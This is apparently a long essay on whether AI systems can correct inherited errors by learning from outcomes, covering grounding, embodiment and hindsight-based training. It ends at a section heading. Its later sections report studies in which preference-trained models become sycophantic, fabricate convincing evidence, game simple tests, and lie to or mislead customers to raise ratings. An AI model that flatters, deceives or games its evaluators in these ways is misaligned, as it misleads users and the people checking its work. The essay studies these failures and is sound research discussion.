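Outcomes can't correct an inherited error if the learner never tries anything that would expose it. Suppose a model's training makes it try some unpromising but correct idea with probability p on each attempt. The chance that it tries the idea at least once in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

AlphaGo put the probability of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. If a model has the same probability of producing a particular solution on each attempt, its chance of finding that solution in 16 attempts is 0.16%. It would need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance, which is feasible for a Go program but not for a clinic testing treatments.

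The penalty for drifting from the starting model is a smaller obstacle. With β at 0.05, an answer whose probability has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 incurs a penalty of 0.05 × ln 5,000, or about 0.43. A reward of 1 for success would exceed that, so training would tend to keep the idea if the model ever came across it.

AlphaGo avoided the problem by looking ahead. Its imitation of human players made move 37 seem very unlikely, but its search through possible continuations favoured the move. This worked because AlphaGo could simulate the rules of Go exactly. But a learner that plans using inherited beliefs about the world will also use them to predict the consequences of its actions, so it may rule out the action that would have shown those beliefs to be wrong.

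Even with plenty of feedback, a learner may improve its predictions without finding the right theory. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes research by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues on whether AI models have progressed from making good predictions to understanding what lies behind them. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, describes one of the group's experiments. The researchers gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned from them, but it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system instead of a single law.

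Corrections in one area may also fail to spread to others. Kraishan found that DeepSeek-R1, which learned partly from automatic checks in mathematics and code, was not reliably less biased than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without extended reasoning. Their average biases, ignoring direction, were 0.275 and 0.249 respectively, and there was no reliable difference in any of the four model families tested. Longer reasoning didn't help either. Telling the models to restate the numbers in a question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested for it, but five are too few to rule out chance.

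### The model raised among flat-earthers

Silver gave a simple version of the blind-spot argument in WIRED's 2026 interview *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. He argues that a language model released into a world where people believe the earth is flat will remain a flat-earther if it can't interact with that world. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes a similar thought experiment from the writer Adam Mastroianni, in which an AI in ancient Greece, fed all human knowledge, answers that nobody can land on the moon because the moon is a god.

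Ancient Greece is a poor example, because the philosopher Anaxagoras taught in the fifth century BC that the moon was made of earth. Human texts rarely all agree, and they contain observations as well as opinions. People have been recording the results of experiments for centuries, so a model might discover a shared error by comparing sources, without running an experiment itself.

Whether it could do so depends on what is in the library. Suppose the flat-earthers have recorded the position of the noon sun on midsummer's day in two towns. It is directly overhead in the first and 7.2° from overhead in the second, 800 km to the north. If the earth is a sphere and the sun is very distant, the towns are a fiftieth of a circle apart, so the earth is 40,000 km around. If the earth is flat, the sun must be close, at a height of 800 / tan 7.2°, or about 6,300 km. Both theories fit, so rereading the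 two reports won't show which is right. A measurement 4,000 km north of the first town would, because the angle there should be 36° on a sphere and only about 32° on a flat earth.

If some traveller's notebook contains that third angle, a model could reject the flat earth by comparing sources. If nobody has ever measured it, Silver is right, at least on this evidence, and someone has to travel north and measure it with a stick. An agent that could make the trip would still need a reason to go, and everything it had read would suggest that the question was settled.

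In some recent cases, reasoning from existing knowledge was enough. Zhang recounts that in May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance, though one that brought together ideas already in the mathematical literature. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reported on physicists who worked with GPT-5.2 on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. They showed by calculation that a certain kind of gluon amplitude, a quantity used to find the probability of a particle interaction, can exist, though physicists had sometimes presumed it could not.

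Calculation can settle questions like these, but choosing between two explanations of the same evidence is harder. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter open model on five episodes, three from the history of science and two invented. The model had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. It was right in 87% of trials with the real names, but in only 48% when the researchers renamed everything, which is no better than guessing. It seems to have recognised the famous episodes instead of working them out. It still scored 100% on the renamed relativity episode, apparently because the formula revealed the answer. The study used one fairly small model and 60 trials per condition, so it is weak evidence about the best current systems.

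### The 1911 test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test that would remove this kind of hindsight. He suggested training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Hassabis proposed this as a test of artificial general intelligence, but it also bears on the blind-spot argument because almost every physicist in 1911 still relied on Newton's theory of gravity.

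Much of what Einstein needed was already in print by then. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists the constant speed of light, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, the equivalence of free fall and weightlessness, and an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. Einstein developed general relativity from these without running new experiments, and astronomers first confirmed its prediction about the bending of starlight in 1919. The system in Hassabis's test would get no new outcomes either. If it passed, reasoning over old text would have been enough to overturn a belief nearly every expert held, and Silver's pessimism about models that only read would look excessive.

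*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) predicts that language models will fail to make discoveries like Einstein's. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: induction infers a rule from many cases, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction invents a new explanation. Einstein had too little data for induction, and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions, so he needed abduction. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the theory's consequences if given Einstein's assumptions, but thinks that finding those assumptions requires a physically consistent world model with sensory grounding. This is a reasonable account of how Einstein worked, but it doesn't clearly show that a system trained on text couldn't reach the same assumptions another way.

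Some people have tried versions of the test. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. According to Zhang, Hla described the photoelectric effect to the model and gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein develop general relativity. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible imitations of old physics writing.

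It is hard to learn much from such failures because the models are so weak. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several historical models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren on which guessing scores about 25%. GPT-1900, which has the same cut-off as Hla's model, got 37% and talkie got 56%, compared with 77% for a small modern model, Qwen3-4B. Models that score this low on school science would not be expected to discover general relativity. Some of the gap is due to a shortage of clean text, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical writing, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

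A success could be misleading too, because later knowledge leaks into the model. Old books enter the training data with modern introductions, footnotes or wrong dates. Despite its 1930 cut-off, talkie can name the American president in 1936 and knows something about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its developers also used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers during later training, after which an early version spoke in listicles.

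Luo and colleagues were stricter with their own model, TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cut-off. The answers in its instruction data contain only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words. To check for leaks, they measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It assigned lower probabilities to events after the cut-off, while a modern Llama model showed little change over time. Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 is no substitute, because such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

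Another option, from *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), is to build artificial worlds with hidden laws and see whether an AI can work out simple theories of them. Because these worlds are invented, researchers could test the strongest current models without worrying that they had already read the answer. They could also give one copy of a model a fixed set of records and let another copy choose its own experiments. The difference between their results would directly measure how much new outcomes add to what a model can work out by reading.

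## Whether understanding requires a body

Silver and Sutton's case for learning from experience is easy to confuse with an older idea, that a machine can't understand the world until it has a body. People often run three claims together:

- The grounding claim: words mean something to a system only if it has had contact with the things they stand for.
- The embodiment claim: intelligence needs a body that senses and acts.
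- The outcome claim: developers should reward AI systems according to what happens after they act or predict.

A developer can accept the outcome claim and reject the other two. A forecasting model that learns from whether bills pass has no body, and its developers don't have to decide whether it knows what a bill is, as long as the feedback improves its forecasts. LeCun, by contrast, wants AI to learn from sensory data such as video but gives reward a minor role. The insect-like robots that Rodney Brooks built at MIT around 1990 had bodies, but engineers designed most of their behaviour by hand.

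### Harnad's dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) makes the classic argument for the grounding claim. Harnad, a cognitive scientist, imagines trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher them, as cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts, but someone with no first language would have no way to begin. Harnad adds in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help.

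Harnad's solution requires contact with only some of the things that words stand for. Suppose a system has learned from examples to tell horses from donkeys by sight and to recognise stripes. If it then reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can identify the first zebra it sees. "Zebra" is grounded through "horse" and "stripes", and most words in a language could be grounded this way. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad calls learning from examples direct grounding and learning from descriptions indirect grounding.

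It isn't obvious how this applies to language models. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad aimed the argument only at symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Harnad thought neural networks escaped the problem as long as they weren't meant to be symbol systems. But the networks Harnad proposed learned to attach names to sensory input, whereas a language model may be pretrained only on text. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is ungrounded.

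Harnad also held that grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem only for people who want to model minds, a limit that later debates often ignore. If an ungrounded program does everything its developers want, they have no reason to demand that its symbols mean anything to it. Still, Harnad suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

### The octopus test

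Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, went further and predicted that a system trained only on text would eventually fail at conversation. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Each pair (e, i) in the relation M consists of an expression e, such as "Open the window!", and something i that a speaker can use e to convey. In this example, i concerns an actual window. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A model trained on text has seen only the expressions, so Bender and Koller argue that it has no evidence from which to learn M.

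In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say a lot. But when a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. Bender and Koller sent a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

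Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about catapults and bears, so the prediction looks much less plausible than it did in 2020. This doesn't quite refute the argument, because most of these chatbots learned from images, human ratings and the results of running code as well as from text. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from such additions, to the extent that they carry information about what speakers intend.

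"Climbing towards NLU" also argues, less convincingly, that no amount of text would be enough. It claims that because people always have new things to say, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That would be true if the octopus could only memorise. But if it had worked out from the messages how ropes, sticks and coconuts behave, it could answer questions that nobody had asked before.

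Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that these tests would provide partial grounding if the developers had equipped the model to recognise and interpret them. Ordinary English text also contains many records of what happened when somebody tried something, such as accident reports and complaints about recipes. If a written test result can partly ground a program, a written account of a collapsed shelf could presumably do something similar for the word "shelf".

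### What text and images have in common

Text can describe the layout of a place to a reader who has never seen it. Suppose the islanders mention that the beach is 3 km from the spring, the spring is 4 km from the cave, and the cave is 5 km from the beach. An octopus that knew some geometry could work out that the lines from the spring to the other two places meet at a right angle. It still couldn't tell which way was north, because the distances fix the map's shape but not its orientation.

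Researchers look for such structure with probes, simple formulas trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the text-only model Llama 2 the names of places and found that a linear probe could estimate their latitude and longitude, including for places the probe had not been trained on. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, cites similar research on colour and directions such as left and right. A probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

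Some researchers make a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It predicts that as neural networks improve, they will come to represent the world in the same way, whether they learn from text, images or something else. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested a version of this by intervening inside models. For each word s, they calculated a direction in the model's activations:

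vₛ = Jᵀuₛ

Here uₛ is the vector the model uses to score the word at its output, and J describes how a small change at an earlier layer affects the last layer, averaged over many inputs. Pushing the activations along vₛ makes the model more likely to produce the word. Two models have different internal coordinates, so Murphy and Brostow used 1,446 words to find the rotation that best matched one model's directions to the other's. They then tested the rotation on words they had left out.

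In one test, researchers took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama 3.1, a text-only model, and rotated it. They added the result to the activations that a photo of a dog had produced in Qwen3-VL, a model that also takes images, and Qwen3-VL identified an elephant. Such swaps worked in 91% of tests on whole images when the direction came from a text-only model. When the researchers altered only one half of a picture of two dogs, Qwen3-VL named the new object in that half 92% of the time. Swaps never worked when the rotation was fitted to shuffled words.

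This resembles the islanders' map. The words' arrangement came from text, and once some were matched to the visual model, others fell into roughly the right places. The result also fits Harnad's idea that a word can inherit its grounding from other words.

However, Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, so it may have learned the arrangement from captions. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers trained without text. The transfer worked to some degree in all 437 pairings, but its effect was only 23% as large as the effect of the classifier's own directions, and about two-thirds of it also went to closely related categories. Even these classifiers had learned 1,000 categories that people chose and named. Vision models trained without labels showed no convincing alignment on this measure, so the agreement may depend heavily on human categories.

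Other tests show that vision and language models agree only coarsely. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used a vision model to find a photo's ten nearest neighbours and a language model to find its caption's ten nearest, then counted how many items appeared on both lists. The average overlap was 13.5% in a collection of 1,024 photo-caption pairs and 0.8% in a collection of 15 million, which is still far above chance. The overlap didn't drop this way between two vision models or two language models. In a large collection, both models might match a car with other cars, but the vision model might match it with cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches it with captions about the same make.

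Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models was weaker in recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues recovered this link with more informative captions in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026). Across 21 language models, agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but not significantly with scores on grade-school mathematics problems. They used samples of 1,024 pairs, so their result doesn't answer the objection about fine detail.

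Models can also be similar for reasons other than the world they describe. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so a shared architecture can produce high scores by itself. Murphy and Brostow's results are harder to explain by architecture alone, because scrambling a classifier's learned layers greatly weakened the transfer. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared 58 models and concluded that models of other kinds of data converge towards language. If so, agreement between a vision model and a language model is poor evidence that either lacks inherited blind spots.

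### Robots, kittens and frisbees

Even if text provides a lot of grounding, intelligence might still need a body. Brooks argued in the early 1990s that AI research should start with mobile robots. Many AI systems at the time built a detailed internal model of the world and then planned with it. Brooks instead connected sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours, so a robot could step over an obstacle when it met one, without a stored map that might be out of date. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review that shares its title with Brooks's best-known paper, quotes a later clarification that robots could have partial models of the world.

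Etzioni's reply to Brooks, *Intelligence without Robots*, argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research. A program that works in an operating system or a database must also deal with a real environment that its designers don't fully control, and experiments on it are much cheaper. Coding agents now work in this kind of environment.

Paolo and colleagues claim in *A Call for Embodied AI* that only agents that live in the world and learn by interacting with it can achieve true understanding. They cite a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which one kitten walked around a carousel while its movements carried a second kitten in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked developed normal visual behaviour. The experiment tested visually guided actions, such as putting out a paw before reaching a surface, so the result mainly supports the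 view that physical skill depends on movement.

Their definition of a body is very broad, though. They count a network router as embodied if it senses traffic, acts on it and learns from the results. On that definition, the embodiment claim is almost the same as saying that an agent should learn from the consequences of its actions, and Silver and Sutton could accept it without building a robot.

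Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) take a more gradual view in *Experience Grounds Language*, which describes five levels of experience: a small body of text, the whole internet, sights and sounds, physical action, and social life. To illustrate, they ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. From text, a model may learn that oranges and baseballs both roll. From video, it could learn that oranges are easier to squash. An agent that handled all three could learn that an orange has a similar weight and texture to a baseball but has a peel like a banana.

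They expected that even a model trained on video would probably fail to say whether a paper or ceramic plate makes a better frisbee, because it had never thrown either. This prediction is now hard to test fairly because their paper has been online since 2020, so a model could have read the question and discussions of it.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics provides better evidence, because models have recently solved problems whose answers nobody had written down. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a question about how little room it takes to turn a needle around. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the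 Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

No system involved in these proofs had ever physically turned a needle, so it is hard to maintain that every kind of intelligence needs its own body. Someone could reply that mathematicians' ideas of space came from their bodies and reached the models through text, or that a human, Alpöge, guided much of the work. Both points are fair, but they support the weaker claim that a system without a body may need to learn from or work with someone who has one.

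The proofs provide less evidence about grounding. Claude can take images as input, so it isn't a pure case of learning from text. On Harnad's account, no performance in mathematics could show that a system's symbols mean anything to it. Chalmers argues that sensory contact isn't necessary, because a "pure thinker" with no senses could still have thoughts that are true or false. His argument is philosophical, so more proofs wouldn't settle whether he is right.

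Physical skill differs from mathematics in ways that matter here. A mathematical problem can be written down completely, its axioms don't change during the attempt, and a program can check the proof. A robot picking up an orange has to act on facts that nobody has written down. If it holds the orange between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least:

N = mg / 2μ

Here m is the orange's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ measures the friction between finger and peel. For a 200-gram orange with μ at 0.5, each finger must press with about 2 newtons. If the peel is wet and μ falls to 0.25, each must press with about 4. A language model can supply the formula and typical values, but it can't determine from text how slippery this orange is. A robot can test this by starting to lift the orange and sensing whether it slips.

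## Judging advice before and after its consequences

Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a purchase or an illness may not learn for months whether it was good, whereas a robot can sense within a second whether an orange is slipping from its grip. Users usually rate advice long before they learn how it turned out, so a model trained on their ratings learns to give advice that seems good when they read it. This can be harmful because training can make advice seem better without making it better.

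### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

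The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of users, we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

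OpenAI's checks before release had much the same weakness as the training. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it. The automated tests also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the new version anyway because the users had reacted positively.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

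People's preference for agreeable answers seems to be fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries. Much of this was a preference for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, people in Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment favored the less agreeable one by 2.3. The preference therefore depends a lot on whom developers ask and how.

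Even a slight preference can have a large effect once a model trains on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the policy that preference training would reach if it worked perfectly. With the drift penalty at strength β, that policy is:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training increases sycophancy most when the starting model π₀ already sometimes agreed with a user's false belief and sometimes corrected it. Suppose π₀ agrees in 10% of its answers, and the reward model scores agreement 0.2 higher than correction. With β at 0.05, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e⁴, or about 55, so the trained model agrees 86% of the time. If π₀ had agreed in only 1 answer in 10,000, the same reward would raise this to about 0.5%.

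Real training only approximates this ideal, but Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common in their experiments and predicted which way a model's behaviour would shift. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising. This penalty wouldn't remove every source of flattery. For example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training.

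### Raters who approved wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested people who were trying to find the truth and were paid more when they did. Thirty-five evaluators each had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, and 10 students had ten minutes to check a program. They judged the work of models before and after preference training.

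Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. On questions that both versions got wrong, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the original model's answers and 65.1% of the trained model's. With a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and for programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to try.

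For the programs, the training reward imitated a hurried rater by checking only the two simplest tests for each problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the problem was the reward and not reinforcement learning itself. However, the models were small, and evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. With an hour, they might have caught most of the errors.

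Extra time is less useful to someone rating advice, because the facts that would show whether the advice was good may not exist yet. A rater can study a conversation about televisions for hours and still not know whether the customer will be happy with the one they buy.

### Foresight and hindsight value

*RLHS*, or reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), proposes showing raters the consequences of advice before they rate it. It simulates those consequences because waiting for real ones is slow and exposing people to bad ones is unethical.

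They define a user's utility, U, as the return (the discounted sum of rewards) from what the user does after the conversation. Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so a rating can only reflect an expectation of it. The two kinds of rating differ in whose beliefs about the world supply that expectation:

foresight value = E[U], with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[U], with s drawn from P(s | w)

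In both formulas, s is the state of the world. In the first, b is the user's belief about it and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. In the second, P is a world model's belief and w is the information the model has. The chatbot's words affect z, so they can raise the foresight value by making the user more optimistic. They can't change P if w excludes the conversation.

In one of the study's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Television A ($1,860) and television C ($1,438) both have 8K. Television B costs $1,010, but its resolution is unspecified. Liang and colleagues score a purchase as −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scores 0.

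Suppose the true chance that B has 8K is 30% (this figure and the 99% below are invented). An honest chatbot says so, and the customer buys C. Buying C scores 1 if B lacks 8K and 0.70 if B has it, for an expected score of 0.91. A dishonest chatbot convinces the customer that B is 99% certain to have 8K. The customer buys B and expects a utility of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the lie has the higher foresight value. But its hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and more persuasion would not raise it.

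### The shopping experiment

The shopping task covered ten kinds of product. In each scenario, the chatbot saw a table of three products with eight features each, some of them unspecified. The customer had one absolute requirement and could learn about the features only by asking the chatbot.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and acted as judge. For each training comparison, the simulated customer talked to two stores' chatbots and then bought one of the products or nothing. For ordinary preference training, the judge then picked the store that had given the more satisfactory service. For hindsight training, the judge was first told whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. In this version, called partial hindsight, the judge had no information about the products the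 customer hadn't bought. A second version, oracle hindsight, gave the judge full information about all the products.

Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They used the comparisons for both reinforcement learning with a reward model and direct preference optimisation, then tested the resulting models on 1,200 other scenarios.

Llama-2-7B trained by reinforcement learning on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' true utility fell to −0.71, which was worse than if they had bought nothing. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility was 0.18.

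*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, examined what the chatbots had learned to say about the cheapest product. Before training on immediate satisfaction, Llama-3-8B claimed that this product had the required feature in 20.9% of cases where the table didn't specify it, and in 11.8% of cases where the table showed it was missing. After training, these figures rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the products suggested that it hadn't become confused about the facts. Training had mostly made what it told customers depend less on those facts.

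### The trial with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with a Llama-3-8B chatbot in one of ten scenarios. Half used a version trained by direct preference optimisation on immediate ratings, and half used a version trained by the same method with partial hindsight. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and chose to keep or return it, and everyone rated the service again.

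| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Users gave the two chatbots nearly equal immediate ratings, so a company that surveyed customers at the end of each conversation would have had no reason to prefer either one. The immediate rating correlated significantly with true utility among people who used the hindsight version, but not among those who used the first chatbot.

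The differences in the other rows are large, but all the consequences were staged. Participants spent about five minutes on a task that paid $1.10, and none of them received a television. The researchers also chose the utility formula, which scores a wrong purchase as −1. A smaller penalty might suit a shop with free returns, and would probably narrow the gap in utility. The second ratings and the regret rate don't depend on the formula, and they show differences in the same direction.

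The trial also didn't test training on people's hindsight ratings, since all the training feedback came from a language model. In a separate check, the model's preferences matched those of the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. This agreement is reassuring for a task with one stated requirement and a price, but it provides little evidence about subtler advice.

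The experiment also may not have needed consequences at all. The chatbot's lies contradicted a table that the researchers had, so a program could have caught them before anyone bought anything by comparing the chatbot's claims with the table, much as a verifiable reward checks answers in mathematics. Hindsight should be more useful where no such table exists, such as in advice about whether to change jobs, but there the simulator would have much less information to work from.

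### Why an inaccurate simulator can help

Hindsight simulation outperformed immediate ratings even with a less accurate simulator. Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with Llama-2-7B, which simulated the outcomes of its own advice less accurately. The trained chatbot still achieved a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 when trained with the larger simulator and −0.71 when trained on immediate ratings.

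The chatbot can't make the simulator's errors larger by talking. Suppose the simulator's estimate of the chance that television B has 8K is 50%, when the true chance is 30%. The lie then has a hindsight value of 0 instead of −0.4, which is wrong, but honest advice to buy C still scores higher, at 0.85. A rater's optimism is also an error, but the chatbot can increase it, and training rewards the chatbot for doing so.

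This protection has limits. If the developer puts the conversation into the simulator's prompt, the chatbot's claims can again influence the simulated outcome. The judge in the experiment also read the conversation, so the chatbot's charm could affect the rating even when the outcome was fixed. And a simulator error that doesn't depend on the chatbot can still be large enough to reverse the ranking. If a simulator has learned from human text that a useless remedy works, it will keep simulating patients who recover, and hindsight training will reinforce the error.

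A chatbot trained with partial hindsight can also mislead by omission. In one example from the study, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, and the table had no information about C's racks. The chatbot said that A was the only one that met the requirement. The customer bought A, found that its racks were adjustable, and had no way of knowing that B would have been $180 cheaper. Oracle hindsight would have revealed this, but real customers rarely learn much about the products they didn't buy.

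### Real clicks, sales and test scores

Companies have already trained systems on what real people did. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a model at Meta that rewrites advertisements. The team took pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their text, marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred, and trained a reward model on these pairs. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, those with the new model got a click rate 6.7% higher than those with a model trained to imitate selected examples.

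Meta would have preferred to count purchases, but these are too rare to give a clear signal. Its reward also combined real outcomes with predictions, because the clicks came from old advertisements and the reward model predicted the score for each new text. *SalesLoop* (2026) did use sales. Over 160 days, its system learned from conversions which potential customers salespeople should contact first, and conversions rose by 4.7% in one province and 8.7% in another. However, the system only ranked customers and did not advise them.

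Teaching is closer to advice, and Silver and Sutton's example of a tutor rewarded by exam results now has a partial test. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained language models to tutor a simulated student, itself a small language model, in mathematics. The reward was based on how much the student improved:

gain = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

A student that goes from solving 40% of attempts to 70% has a gain of 0.5, because it has made half of the possible improvement. An earlier system retested the student on the same problem with the tutor's words still visible, so the tutor could most easily raise its reward by giving away the answer. Macina and colleagues instead tested the student on a new problem of the same type and hid everything the tutor said, leaving the student with only its own notes.

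That removed the benefit of giving away answers, but a tutor trained on the gain alone still handed over the solution in 61% of conversations. Doing so no longer raised the student's score but didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. The researchers had to add a language model that read the conversations and penalised tutors for handing over solutions or making false statements. Even with a measured outcome as the reward, they needed a judgement about the tutoring itself. Training also made the tutor less likely to set independent work, a useful habit, because its benefits come after the single conversation that the reward covered.

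A simulated student may not learn as people do. *StudentSim* (2026) reports that experts preferred tutors trained with a simulator based on real learners' behaviour to those trained with a model only told to act as a student, though the experts again judged the tutoring rather than its results. Measuring real learning is feasible. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people on new questions modelled on the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, before and after an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, and its results were statistically equivalent to those of human tutors.

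Northcutt and colleagues used these scores to compare tutors, not to train them. The second test also came right after the lesson. A 2026 review by Adak, Hazra and colleagues, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, found that evidence is especially limited on whether students retain what they learned or can apply it elsewhere.

### When outcomes reward manipulation

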